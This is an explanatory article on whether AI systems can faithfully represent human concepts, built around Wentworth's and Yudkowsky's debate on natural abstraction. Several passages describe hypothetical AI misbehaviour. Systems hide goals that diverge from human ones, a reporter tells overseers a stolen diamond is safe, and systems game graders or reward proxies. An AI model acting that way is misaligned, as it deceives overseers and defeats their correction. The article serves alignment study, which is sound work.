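# Whether AI Systems Have Enough Capacity to Represent Human Concepts Faithfully

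## The question and what capacity means

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their builders intend. Many proposals in the field assume that when people tell a system to protect humans or to be honest, something inside the system stands for what people mean by "human" and "honest". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth described how this assumption could fail. A faithful and robust translation of human concepts, he wrote, might be so long in the system's "internal language" that it "wouldn't fit in the system".

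Wentworth's post tries to trace his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone on the present course, to one difference in belief. He suggests it is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds modelling the same world converge on largely the same high-level concepts. Wentworth leans towards accepting the hypothesis and guesses that Yudkowsky rejects it, so he works out what would follow if it failed badly. An AI system could not take on human values, or follow instructions as people mean them, because it could not represent those values or meanings internally. Interpretability research, which studies what networks compute internally, would find only loose correlations that break down in new situations. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right about this.

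The remark about fitting is the extreme version, which Wentworth flags as an oversimplification. He expects the translation to be long in the system's internal language, so that instilling it requires very high precision. A bigger system might have room for a translation that doesn't fit in a smaller one, but a long translation is hard to instil through training even when there is room for it. A rule that takes 30 bits to write down is one of about a billion rules of that length, while a rule of a million bits is one of 2 to the power of a million. Unless the training examples supply about a million bits of evidence, a great many of those other rules will agree with the intended one on every example. Which of them the system learns then depends on the training process's preference for some rules over others.

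### Ontology and translation

In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts and variables that a mind or a model uses to describe the world. Someone looking at a garden sees trees, a hedge and some shade. An AI system might describe the same garden as a grid of small cubes, each with a density, a moisture level and a chemical make-up, and have no variable for "tree". A translation of "tree" would be a rule, written in the system's variables, that picks out the regions of the grid people would call trees.

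The translation is faithful if it picks out the same things as the human concept in familiar cases. "Tall, rooted, woody and in leaf" might do that for every plant in a city park in July. The translation is robust if it stays faithful in unfamiliar cases and under optimisation, which is much harder. This rule fails in January, when many trees have no leaves. It fails worse if a system earns reward for each tree it adds, because the easiest way to satisfy the rule may be to put wooden posts in the ground and attach a few leaves to them.

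Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define translation formally. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything they both observe but explain those observations with different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent translates into Bob's terms if it is a function of his, so that the value of his latent determines the value of hers. An approximate translation allows a little uncertainty and requires only H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε, where H measures the uncertainty left about Alice's latent once Bob's is known and ε is the small amount allowed. This condition defines when a translation exists, but it doesn't limit the length of the function or the number of steps needed to evaluate it, which are the points on which capacity matters.

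### Four kinds of capacity

A neural network is a stack of layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. The network's learned parameters, called weights, determine how each layer turns the previous list into the next. "Fit in the system" could refer to at least four limits on a network.

A layer's width is the number of activations it has. A layer of width 256 can represent at most 256 concepts if each concept's direction is at right angles to all the others. Networks represent more concepts than this by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

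Stored bits are the total information that the weights can retain from training. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small language models on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a trained model can compress them only if it has memorised them. The amount memorised stops rising once the model is full. Their models levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits did not add capacity.

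Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes earlier work, including an estimate from synthetic facts, as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the random-data approach on its own family of models and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. These figures depend on the kind of data and the training method, so none is a safe basis for estimating how many human concepts a model can store.

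The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a given language. For translation, the relevant version is conditional complexity, which Morris and colleagues define as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given θ, whose own length isn't counted. If x is a human concept and θ is the system's ontology, this is the length of the translation Wentworth had in mind. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) had already described human judgement in similar terms, noting that because a brain is finite, some finite message describes every judgement its owner would make, though that message need not be small. No algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but compression gives upper bounds. Finding a short translation therefore shows that the concept has low complexity relative to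 the system's ontology, while years of failing to find one are only weak evidence that its complexity is high.

The last limit is computation, the number of steps available for an answer. Measures of length don't account for it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) criticizes both Shannon's and Kolmogorov's theories of information for assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. It proposes a separate measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

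Multiplication shows how widely these limits can differ. A plain table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers up to 999 has a million entries of up to 20 bits each, or 20 million bits. The largest network in the Morris team's capacity table, with eight layers of width 256, stored about 27 million bits, so the table would fit. It would not fit in a single-layer network of the same width, which stored about 4 million. A table for numbers up to 9,999 needs about 2.7 billion bits, a hundred times what the larger network can hold. Yet the rule for long multiplication takes a few lines to write down however large the numbers are, though using it takes some extra steps per answer. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) uses lookup tables to make the general point that enough memory can reduce computing to almost nothing.

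Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives an example of the opposite case, a number that fits easily if capacity is measured by description length but not if it is measured by computation. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1. "The first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" describes another number unambiguously in one line, but nobody had a comparably efficient algorithm that provably outputs it.

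Something similar could happen to ordinary concepts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a predictor that models the world as low-level physics. Such a model can be short to write down, since every atom obeys the same few laws, and still have an enormous number of variables. They note that with 10^13 variables, almost any question might require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the work on each one is trivial. A translation of "tree" for that predictor might be short but too slow to use.

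### Looking for a concept inside a network

Researchers who want to know whether a network has a concept usually look at its activations. The prevailing view, which *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks encode concepts such as sentiment or factual truth as directions. For example, if a layer has only two activations, a and b, and 0.6a + 0.8b is high for pictures with trees and low for other pictures, then (0.6, 0.8) is the tree direction. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in this or a similar way.

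A probe is a small classifier trained to read a named property from a network's activations. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes a linear version, which takes the activations h of one layer, computes Wh + b, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, while the network stays frozen. A linear probe that works is itself a short translation. For a yes-or-no concept, it consists of one number per unit of width and a threshold. It is faithful at least on the data used to test it.

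It is less clear what else a probe's success shows. *Emergent Manifold Separability* cites earlier studies showing that a wide layer offers so many directions that linear probes can score highly even on control tasks with random labels. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that probes detect correlations in the activations, which need not be the variables that cause the network's behaviour. It also classes probing among the methods that start from a list of human concepts and look for matching components, rather than taking the network apart and studying what each part does. Methods that start from such a list will not find a concept that has no human name. Researchers built up a large catalogue of probe results between 2016 and 2019, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still warns readers to be careful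 about what they conclude from the mere presence of information.

Asking the system directly has its own problem, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with an AI that operates the sensors and machinery of a vault holding a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge, and two very different reporters would answer those cases correctly. One, a direct translator, puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. The other, a human simulator, works out what a person watching the predicted video would say.

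The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers until somebody steals the diamond and rigs the camera so well that no viewer could tell. The direct translator then reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. So a system can answer accurately about diamonds in ordinary cases without translating "diamond" from the predictor's own variables at all.

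### Representing, using and caring

Arguments about whether AI systems "have" human concepts often mix three questions: whether a system can represent a concept, whether it uses the concept in its own computation, and whether it cares about the concept, in the sense of pursuing goals that involve it.

Representing something takes more than carrying information about it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but no process in the tree uses them to determine that age, an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026). Some philosophers would include use in the definition of representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses criteria by the philosopher Harding, under which a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information to perform its task and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the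 property. The paper drops the second requirement. A looser sense of "represent" is more useful for the capacity question, because a system can have room for information it doesn't use.

Wentworth gave an extreme example of that difference in the comments under his post. In it, an AI models the entire world with quantum fields. Its model contains human beings, and so in a sense it contains their ontology, but none of its own reasoning uses human concepts. A commenter objected that such a system could work out human terms when it needed them, much as a physicist can still solve a mechanics problem without relativity. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that it would have no reason to, since the quantum model predicts the effects of its actions better. Another participant conceded that the set-up is computationally intractable, which weakens it as a forecast, but the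 example still shows that a model can contain a concept without using it.

Whether a system cares about human values is a further question from whether it can represent them. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner specifies. The owner, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, asks for her to be far from the building's centre, and the gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. Many readers took this as a prediction that AI would struggle to understand common sense. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a preface of May 2024. He said he had not claimed that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and that their complexity bears on what it takes to make a system want the right thing. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) had already presented the dispute as a short dialogue. One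 side points out that language models grasp common sense quite easily, and the other answers that the argument was always about caring.

If a concept does not fit in a system, the system can neither use it nor care about it, which is why Wentworth's strict form is so bleak. Even if the concept fits, the system may not use it or care about it. Yudkowsky made this point in his reply to Wentworth's post. He doubts that machine learning can robustly point a system at the intended goal, even if some "not-too-large adequate mapping" from that goal to the AI's ontology exists at training time. He guessed that more of their disagreement was about this. Wentworth answered that it probably was not, because he has no faith in that kind of training either.

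There are three main views on whether AI systems lack the capacity to represent human concepts faithfully. One is that powerful systems may come to think in terms so foreign that a translation of the concepts people care about is impractically long, or does not fit. Another is that any system good at predicting people must already contain their concepts, because people act on those concepts. The third is that systems have ample room for human concepts, and the hard part is getting them to act on those concepts.

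## The case that the translation may not fit

Neither Wentworth nor Yudkowsky claims that human concepts will fail to fit inside AI systems, and Wentworth thinks natural abstraction is unlikely to fail. His account of what would follow if it failed is still worth examining, because several of its steps also hold if the translation fits but is long.

### Wentworth's conditional argument

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth expects somebody to build superhuman agents that pursue goals, and he expects people to have almost no bargaining power against them. What happens to people then depends on the agents' goals. This first step of the argument is independent of any claim about concepts, but it makes any mistake about them more serious, since nobody could correct it afterwards.

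He then supposes that the agents' ontologies are fundamentally alien, which means that the natural abstraction hypothesis has failed. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that it takes far fewer numbers to describe what matters about a system at a distance than to describe the whole system. For example, the temperature and pressure of the air in a room take far fewer numbers to state than the positions of its molecules. The second is that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and the third is that different minds settle on the same ones. It is hard to doubt that useful summaries exist, since people get by with small brains in a very large world, but an AI system might use different ones from people.

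The translation may not fit if an AI's senses differ from a person's. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of a system that lacks the concept "blue" because its sensors don't register colour. It tentatively suggests that, for any concept, a system with the right set of senses could observe the same world without forming that concept. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Wentworth's post, expected an advanced AI to have completely different sensors and actuators from a person's.

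Lacking a sensor is a different problem from lacking capacity, though. If nothing in a system's observations varies with colour, no function of its variables gives the colour, however long the function is. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the uncertainty left about "blue" stays above ε at every capacity, and reducing it requires a new input, such as a camera.

Different variables needn't mean a long translation either. One sailor might give a ship's position as a distance and bearing from a lighthouse, and another as two coordinates on a grid. The descriptions share no variables, but a line of trigonometry converts one into the other. The strict form of the argument requires both that the system's concepts differ from human ones and that any rule relating them be too long to store. Wentworth assumes this for the sake of the argument and offers no evidence for it.

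If the translation of human concepts does not fit within an AI system's capacity, value alignment and instruction following both fail, because a system cannot pursue or obey something it cannot represent. If the translation is long but fits, both are possible in principle but hard to instil through training.

Wentworth allows one exception, corrigibility, which is the disposition of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off. He says Yudkowsky hopes this concept is natural enough to translate even into a very alien ontology. Builders could then aim for corrigibility and leave out the rest of human values. This exception would be just as useful if the other concepts could be translated, but only at great length.

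If an AI system cares about keeping humans around, Wentworth expects it to keep whatever matches its own concept of "human", and to replace existing people with something that matches equally well and uses fewer resources. This could happen even if the translation fits but is wrong about a few cases, provided the system searches hard for those cases, as with the wooden posts that pass for trees. One commenter was less sure that the result would be worthless, since a being that scores extremely high on an alien measure of humanness might still be human in the ways that matter to people. That is possible, but only if the errors in the translation happen not to affect those qualities.

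The next conclusion, that interpretability could never deliver more than weak correlations, requires a stronger premise than the failure of alignment does. A translation too long to fit in the system could still fit in a larger program outside it that reads the system's activations and describes them in human terms. For interpretability to fail too, the translation must be too long for any tool that researchers could build and check. If it is long but within that limit, researchers still have to tell it apart from wrong translations, the same difficulty that arises in training.

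Wentworth adds that ontologies only become more alien as systems become more powerful. This is a separate empirical claim, and it is in some tension with the idea that the translation doesn't fit, since more powerful systems have often been larger and had more room.

His story ends with AI systems that know their goals must diverge from human goals and therefore hide them. The strict form weakens this argument, because a system needs some representation of both sets of goals to compare them and know that they diverge. A system with no grasp of human goals could still predict that people will switch it off if it behaves in certain ways, which might be reason enough to hide its plans. But this requires a good model of human behaviour, and it is an open question how good such a model can be without human concepts.

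David Jilk made a related objection in the comments. He argued that a system whose ontology had nothing in common with ours could not read our books or follow our equations, so it would have to rebuild science from the beginning. Experiments take time however fast the system thinks, so this would take decades or perhaps centuries, during which people could unplug it. If the system does share enough with us to learn physics from a textbook, it can probably extend that overlap until it understands our values too. Jilk's argument is effective against a total failure of translation, but less so if physics translates easily and values don't, which is close to what Yudkowsky expects.

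### Yudkowsky's graded version

Wentworth takes item 33 of *List of Lethalities* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky's position. It describes AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Yudkowsky wrote that the contents of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, are very likely "nothing that would translate well into comprehensible human thinking". He applied this to the whole model, without separating easy concepts from hard ones.

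He draws finer distinctions in a June 2024 comment under Wentworth's post. He expects noticeable overlap with human concepts in the purely predictive parts of a model of nature, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less overlap on actions and on affordances, meaning the things an object lets an agent do. A chair, for example, lets a person sit, and a system without a body has little use for that category except in predicting people. He expects the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the inner workings of the mind that uses them.

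Yudkowsky gives "easy to understand" as an example of a reflective concept. Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and an AI system may have nothing that corresponds to effort. It might sort problems by how well each of seven families of methods works on them, or only into those it can predict and those it can't. Yudkowsky still thinks this concept may be general enough for some mapping to exist. He is more worried about corrigibility and human values, which he considers heavily reflective. He adds that most people fail to notice when a concept depends on their own internals, because they mistake its boundary for a feature of the world.

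Martin Randall, another commenter, noted that this is far from item 33. A mind that is alien on a staggering scale might have no thoughts about electrons at all. Randall was cautious about calling it a change of mind, since Yudkowsky did not present it as one and has said he isn't particularly happy with the 2022 list. Still, Yudkowsky's comment is more useful than item 33 for the capacity question, because it gives a reason for some translations to be longer than others.

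Commenters disagreed about which concepts count as reflective. When Eli Tyre asked for examples, one reply listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Randall disagreed about marriage. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest might say that two people were never married, while Randall would say that they were, because the two give different weight to religion and law. Tyre wondered whether human values are reflective, given that an observer can describe what an animal species values from the outside. Another commenter answered that many human values refer back to the person who holds them, such as wanting to be happy or to have some control over one's own future. By contrast, a robot that only wants less blue in the world has values that hardly refer to the robot.

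Another suggested reply is that any reflective concept can be unrolled by adding facts about the speaker. "Easy to understand" then becomes "easy for a human to understand", which is a fact about the environment that an AI system can study like any other. Unrolling makes the concept longer because the translation now has to refer to how human minds work. If the system already has a detailed model of human minds, the translation can refer to that model and stay short. If it doesn't, the translation has to include the necessary psychology. Reflective concepts are therefore the most plausible candidates for very long translations, but only in a system that contains little information about people.

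Wentworth replied about a year and a half after Yudkowsky's comment, starting from the same observation. He wrote that "easy for a human to understand" may well be a natural concept for anything that has to predict humans, although he was not confident of it. An AI system could have this concept and use it quite differently from a person, who applies it to their own thinking. This is a reason not to imagine the system's thoughts by analogy with one's own, but builders can still use the concept, so long as they don't expect the system to care about it.

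Wentworth also doubted that the first uses of a powerful AI would need many reflective concepts. He has in mind hard science and engineering, without even an interface in ordinary language. He had also come to suspect that corrigibility is not a reflective concept. Yudkowsky defines it indirectly. An AI imagines building another AI while knowing that it is prone to errors, and asks how it would want that other AI to behave. This definition is very reflective, but the resulting behaviour might have a simpler description. Wentworth thinks he sees one in the way agents treat instrumental goals, which they pursue only as means to something else. If he is right, the concept that Yudkowsky most needs to translate is one of the easier ones. This is still a conjecture, and nobody has fully defined corrigibility.

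Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different difficulty. Human minds also differ from one another, so the gap between a person and an AI system seems to be a matter of degree, and he asked how much difference is too much. No fixed amount could answer this, because the effect of a difference depends on what an agent does with the concept. Two friends with slightly different ideas of "helpful" get along because neither is looking for the most extreme case that fits the word. The same small difference could be disastrous in an agent that is looking for that case.

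Some readers doubted that Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on concepts. In the comments under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, one of them divided a mind into its model of the world and everything else, including its plans and goals, and took Yudkowsky's talk of alien minds to be mainly about the second part. An AI system could then contain a compact concept of human flourishing while its builders did not know what the rest of the system was doing with it. The commenter reckoned that someone with this view would still put the chance of doom at 90 per cent or more even if the natural abstraction hypothesis were true. Another commenter, who had worked at MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered being less optimistic than Yudkowsky about matching ontologies. According to this commenter, Yudkowsky had thought that progress in AI would probably solve the problem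 along the way, because a concept such as carbon atoms in a diamond is stable.

### The quantum-field example

Wentworth's quantum-field AI has people in its model but never reasons with their concepts, and he describes how it could still interact with them. To hold a conversation, it would simulate what follows from each sound it could make, then make the one that leads to its target outcome. To pass an exam, it would predict which marks on the paper cause the grader, considered as a physical object, to award points, without needing to work out what the questions mean. Wentworth concludes that anyone giving this system an instruction would have to specify it in full at the level of quantum fields.

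Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that this example undermines the claim that a translation may not fit. Even if such a specification sounds impractically long, a system that routinely represents whole people as quantum fields has plenty of room for a translation. Faced with a moral dilemma, it could simulate a philosopher its users trust and report what the philosopher says.

A commenter who defended the example replied that the difficulty begins when no human overseer is present. While a person approves or rejects each of the system's actions, "what the human accepts" refers to real decisions that the system can predict. Once the person has gone, the phrase refers to what somebody would have accepted, and the system has to infer that using its own concepts.

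The defender gave the example of a system trained with a reward whenever its output matches what a certain philosopher said. The system might learn to work out what the philosopher believes. It might instead learn to predict the sound waves in one region of air in the philosopher's room, or the state of one part of the memory of the computer that holds the philosopher's works. All three rules would score perfectly during training. But if the philosopher left the room, a system that had learned to predict the sound waves would go on optimising for something that no longer had anything to do with philosophy. The same would happen to a system that had learned to predict the computer's memory if somebody reorganised it. Testing on held-out examples would not expose the problem, because the philosopher was in the room for those as well.

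A preference for short rules might make matters worse, because a rule about a region of air can be shorter than one about the philosopher's beliefs. In a physical model of the observable universe, about 330 bits are enough to pick out any cubic metre at any second in its history, so the region of air takes few bits to specify, whereas a rule about the philosopher's beliefs must define belief in terms of fields.

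Dukakis did not expect a real system to go wrong in this way. Training documents come from many sources, so a model gains little from learning where each one is stored, while learning to translate its internal terms reliably into English helps it with every English document. A system that did badly on data produced after its training would also cost its company money, giving the company a strong reason to fix it. The defender answered that in the worrying cases there is no later data. The system acts on its prediction of what a person would have said, but no person says anything, so nothing shows that the action was a mistake.

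Earlier in the exchange, Dukakis asked whether alignment is hard in this story because the AI cannot represent human values, or because it also has many unsatisfactory representations of them and no good way to find the right one. The defence of the example supports only the second explanation. It is a good argument that even a system with unlimited capacity could settle on the wrong referent.

### Better predictions and different concepts

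Another commenter went further than Wentworth and rejected the natural abstraction hypothesis outright, while expecting powerful AI systems to understand humans perfectly well. The commenter argues that people predict the world using human concepts, with some error, and that a powerful AI system will aim for much less error. Beyond some level of accuracy, the commenter claims, every ontology that is accurate enough is very different from ours, and some are also far more complex.

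The commenter describes a four-year-old who divides the world into good people and evil people. The child thinks governments do bad things because they have evil people in them, and that the solution is to replace those people with good ones. An adult can fully understand this reasoning and still see that it has almost nothing to do with how governments work. A powerful AI system would be like the adult, and we would be like the child. Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter compared nineteenth-century doctors, who sorted symptoms loosely into diseases, with a system that models the mechanisms of the body and the immune system.

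The commenter expects very powerful systems to converge with one another and only denies that they converge on the concepts people use, which is an unusual way for the hypothesis to fail. The example of the adult and the child also makes the strict form look less likely, because the adult has no trouble representing the child's theory. The medical comparison supports the same conclusion. A detailed model of the body may have no variable for "fever", but a threshold on body temperature recovers it. The model has nothing that corresponds to an imbalance of the four humours, but it could be extended with an account of what physicians who believed in humours thought and did. That translation is longer because it describes the believers as well as the body, but there is no obvious reason why it should be too long to store.

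Concepts of this second sort do cause trouble for robustness. If a concept rests on a mistaken picture of the world, there may be no fact about what it refers to in unfamiliar cases. One commenter compared people to thermostats. A thermostat's ordinary behaviour is consistent with wanting its sensor, the room or the entire world to be at a certain temperature. Charlie Steiner thought that human goals are similarly ambiguous. Someone who wants to survive also drives a car, which might mean that they misjudge the risks or that survival was never their only goal. Another participant objected that if there were no fact about what people want overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem. This is a fair objection to the extreme view that people's goals are never definite, but not to the more moderate view that they are definite in most situations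 and indefinite in the strange ones that a powerful optimiser might bring about. More capacity would not help in those strange situations, because there would be no correct answer to store.

The argument from prediction error also has gaps, which the commenter acknowledged. It does not establish that a strong optimiser's goals will be in its own low-error ontology, or that goals in that ontology will lead to outcomes that are worthless to people. The commenter mainly worried about how to turn a system that can predict human judgements into one that has human standards as its goal. This requires a way to change the system's goals with a predictable effect, and the commenter doubted that people would have one. The worry applies even if the system represents human concepts well.

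One remark in the thread describes how a translation could literally fail to fit. A system might devote very little of its capacity to modelling the world and the rest to choosing good actions. Its world model could then be good enough for its purposes but too small to represent the full human ontology. Narrow systems are already like this. A chess program can beat every human player without representing what people value. But Wentworth's argument also requires a system so much more powerful than humanity that people cannot bargain with it or stop it, and the system would have to achieve this with a model too small to hold the concepts its opponents act on.

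## The case that a system that predicts people already has their concepts

A system that has to bargain with people or outwit them must predict what they will do, which depends on what they believe and want. On this view, any system with limited capacity that predicts people well will end up storing something close to their concepts. Limited capacity is then a reason to expect AI systems to have human concepts, whereas in Wentworth's worst case it prevents this.

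### Why distant things need only small summaries

The view rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth uses noise to explain why different minds might settle on the same concepts. Each of the vast number of molecules in a tree slightly disturbs the air, but the air's random motion soon swamps these disturbances. Someone across the field therefore learns nothing about any single molecule, but can still see the tree's height and the position of its branches. Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if it summarises everything about a thing that is relevant far away, and if the summary doesn't depend too much on what exactly counts as far away.

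Suppose a building has 1,000 identical lamps along its front, each either on or off. Recording which lamps are on takes 1,000 bits. From a hill five kilometres away, the lamps blur into a single glow whose brightness depends only on how many are lit. That number is between 0 and 1,000, so it fits in 10 bits. A system needs only those 10 bits to predict what people see from the hill or what a pilot sees passing overhead. If X is the full pattern of lamps, f(X) is the number lit and Y is any distant observation, then P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), which means that once the number is known, knowing the full pattern doesn't improve the prediction of Y.

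A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains the trees but has no variable for "tree". Neural networks trained for prediction often have one, as a single neuron or a direction in their activations. Wentworth attributes the difference to capacity. The simulation can carry all the molecular detail from one step to the next, while real systems "won't have anywhere near that capacity any time soon", so they have to work with summaries.

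The review *Natural Abstractions* (2023) separates the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the redundant information hypothesis, which is a particular mathematical description of those abstractions. The number of lit lamps is redundant in this sense because the pilot could still work it out if fog covered the hill. The claim about similar abstractions could be true even if the hypothesis is wrong. The review proves several of the theoretical results and also criticises the agenda's progress and relevance to alignment.

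The lamp example has only one obvious summary, but the real world has many, and human concepts might be only some of them. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers this worry by treating naturalness as a matter of degree. A concept is more natural the more simply learning algorithms represent it, with more weight given to algorithms that learn our universe efficiently, so AI systems are most likely to use the most natural concepts. This definition helps rank the candidates, but it can't guarantee that the human concept comes first.

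### From trees to people

Wentworth thinks "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way "tree" is, and that values are part of the summary of a human, much as a branching pattern is part of the summary of a tree. Human values may seem too messy for this, since evolution assembled them from whatever heuristics happened to help our ancestors reproduce. He replies that a tree's biology is just as messy, and "tree" is still a good summary. In 2020 he gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

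Wentworth later clarified that he was confident about the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. He was much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. Even "human" may be a less clear natural abstraction than he suggests. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* thought that carbon atoms arranged as diamond are a clear natural abstraction, but that people mean different things by "human" and will disagree more once technology can produce variations on humans. The commenter suspected that "thinking being" is the more natural category. If so, a system could have a good concept of flourishing that gives no special place to humans.

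Another commenter in the same thread gave a more direct answer to Yudkowsky's point that values depend on human internals. Human behaviour also depends on those internals, and so does anything closely tied to it, such as a market or an election. Predicting people by treating them as agents with goals takes little computation, so an efficient model of such a system should contain human values as "somewhat explicit variables". The commenter also expected, with less confidence, that the model would represent how people's values would change if they thought more about them. Someone who watches a younger cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will come to care about.

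How small that summary could be depends on how human motivation works. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that evolution routed motivation through a few channels that carry little information. Without such channels, it claims, inferring people's goals from their behaviour would take an unreasonable number of examples. Its author is confident of the direction of the argument but not of the numbers. Even if the argument is right, a short list of drives is only part of what a predictor needs. Two people can be equally hungry and disagree about whether eating pork is wrong, so their drives alone aren't enough to predict which of them will refuse it.

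### Predicting a pupil's mistakes

The commenter compared the task to predicting the errors that a varied group of students will make on a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. For example, when asked for 52 − 38, most students write 14. Some write 26 because they take the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. Others write 24 because they borrow a ten for the units column but forget to take it away from the tens, and a few write 13 or 15 after miscounting.

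Predicting these answers by storing the common ones for every problem would take a very long list, since there are 4,005 ways to subtract a two-digit number from a larger two-digit number and about 40 million ways with four-digit numbers. A predictor can instead store the method of subtraction and a short note on each kind of mistake, such as "right answer plus ten" for the forgotten borrowing in this problem and "right answer plus or minus one" for the miscounting. It can then also predict answers to problems that no pupil in its data has attempted.

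This saving depends on how much the predictor has to predict. For a single pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, it could store that faulty procedure without storing correct subtraction. The right answer becomes useful when there are many pupils, or when the predictor has to forecast more than their written answers. Pupils also check their work, copy from whoever is usually right and argue with the teacher about marks. All of these behaviours depend on the right answer, which the pupils were aiming for, and a predictor that didn't represent it would have to learn each pattern separately.

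The same reasoning covers people who fail to live up to their values. A participant in the thread objected that what people pursue is often very different from what they profess. The commenter replied that a good predictor would represent professed values too, because people use them to understand themselves, which affects what they do. Someone who wants to eat fewer biscuits may keep buying them but put them on the top shelf. A model that contains only a liking for biscuits would predict the purchase but not where the person puts them.

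Every subtraction problem has one right answer, though, and the same short rule always gives it. The participant doubted that even one person's values, whether professed or idealised, form a coherent framework that extends to very unfamiliar circumstances. A predictor can record which value a person puts first in each familiar situation, but that gives it little basis for predictions in new ones.

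*Training human models is an unsolved problem* raises a more general objection. Its author used to think that the right sort of human model, trained to predict accurately, would learn human values automatically, but now leans towards thinking that no such model exists, because any model expressive enough to learn human values is also expressive enough to predict people without thinking of them the way people do. The pupil with the faulty procedure is a small example. A limit on capacity rules out the most wasteful alternatives, such as the list of 40 million problems, but several compact models may remain, and the one people use need not be the smallest. The author concludes that builders may have to train models explicitly to think about humans as humans do.

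### Language and science

Most people who make this case today are thinking of language models, which learn from text that people wrote. Ebenezer Dukakis argued that training on English rewards a good mapping from internal terms to words. He also expected a preference for simple models to make the internal ontology itself more like an English speaker's. A system whose concepts already match the vocabulary has less to translate, and so less to store.

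Beren (2023) gives a reason this might extend to values. *Computational anatomy of human values* claims that human values are primarily linguistic concepts, which people acquire through unsupervised learning, mostly from language. If so, a language model learns from much the same material that gives people their values. Beren describes the account as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details, but believes its central point.

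Fluent use of words is weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. One commenter imagined the pharaoh Khufu asking a time traveller about the coming harvest. The traveller bases the forecast on knowledge of plant viruses and slow changes in the Earth's orbit, but explaining these could lead to execution, so the traveller says that the sun god Ra will provide. If Khufu could read the traveller's brain, he would find the neurons for "Ra" active at the right moment and wrongly conclude that they think alike.

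An AI system might likewise use "honest" correctly in every conversation but do its planning in other terms. The traveller does have Khufu's concept, though, and doesn't rely on it, just as the adult understands a child's theory of good and evil people without relying on it.

David Jilk argues that a system sharing no concepts with people would have to rebuild science by itself, would be bad at manipulating people, and would fail to identify them as a threat to it. The systems that could do serious harm soon are therefore likely to share many human concepts. Much of science is also written in terms of human concerns. A report on a painkiller trial, for example, is hard to follow without some grasp of pain and of why the patients had to consent.

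A system could learn from instrument readings instead of text, but it would still have to work out what each instrument was measuring. It might also pass exams by predicting the grader, as in Wentworth's quantum-field example, but that would be less useful in the laboratory, where no grader decides the result of an experiment. The argument still supports shared concepts in physics better than shared values.

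### Shallow, patchy or temporary concepts

A concept that a system uses only for prediction may be shallow. A talented actor can play a serial killer convincingly without any real understanding of the urge to kill. One commenter applied this comparison to a language model playing Abraham Lincoln, which would work from a lossy model of what people mean by kindness. Another accepted the comparison and pointed out that an actor behaves like Lincoln on a film set but quite differently when the police detain him. A third expected AI systems to form some concept of emotions such as awe, but not to understand how those emotions feel. Such a concept may be enough to recognise awe in a face or a diary, but may not be enough to judge whether an unfamiliar form of life has anything worth calling awe.

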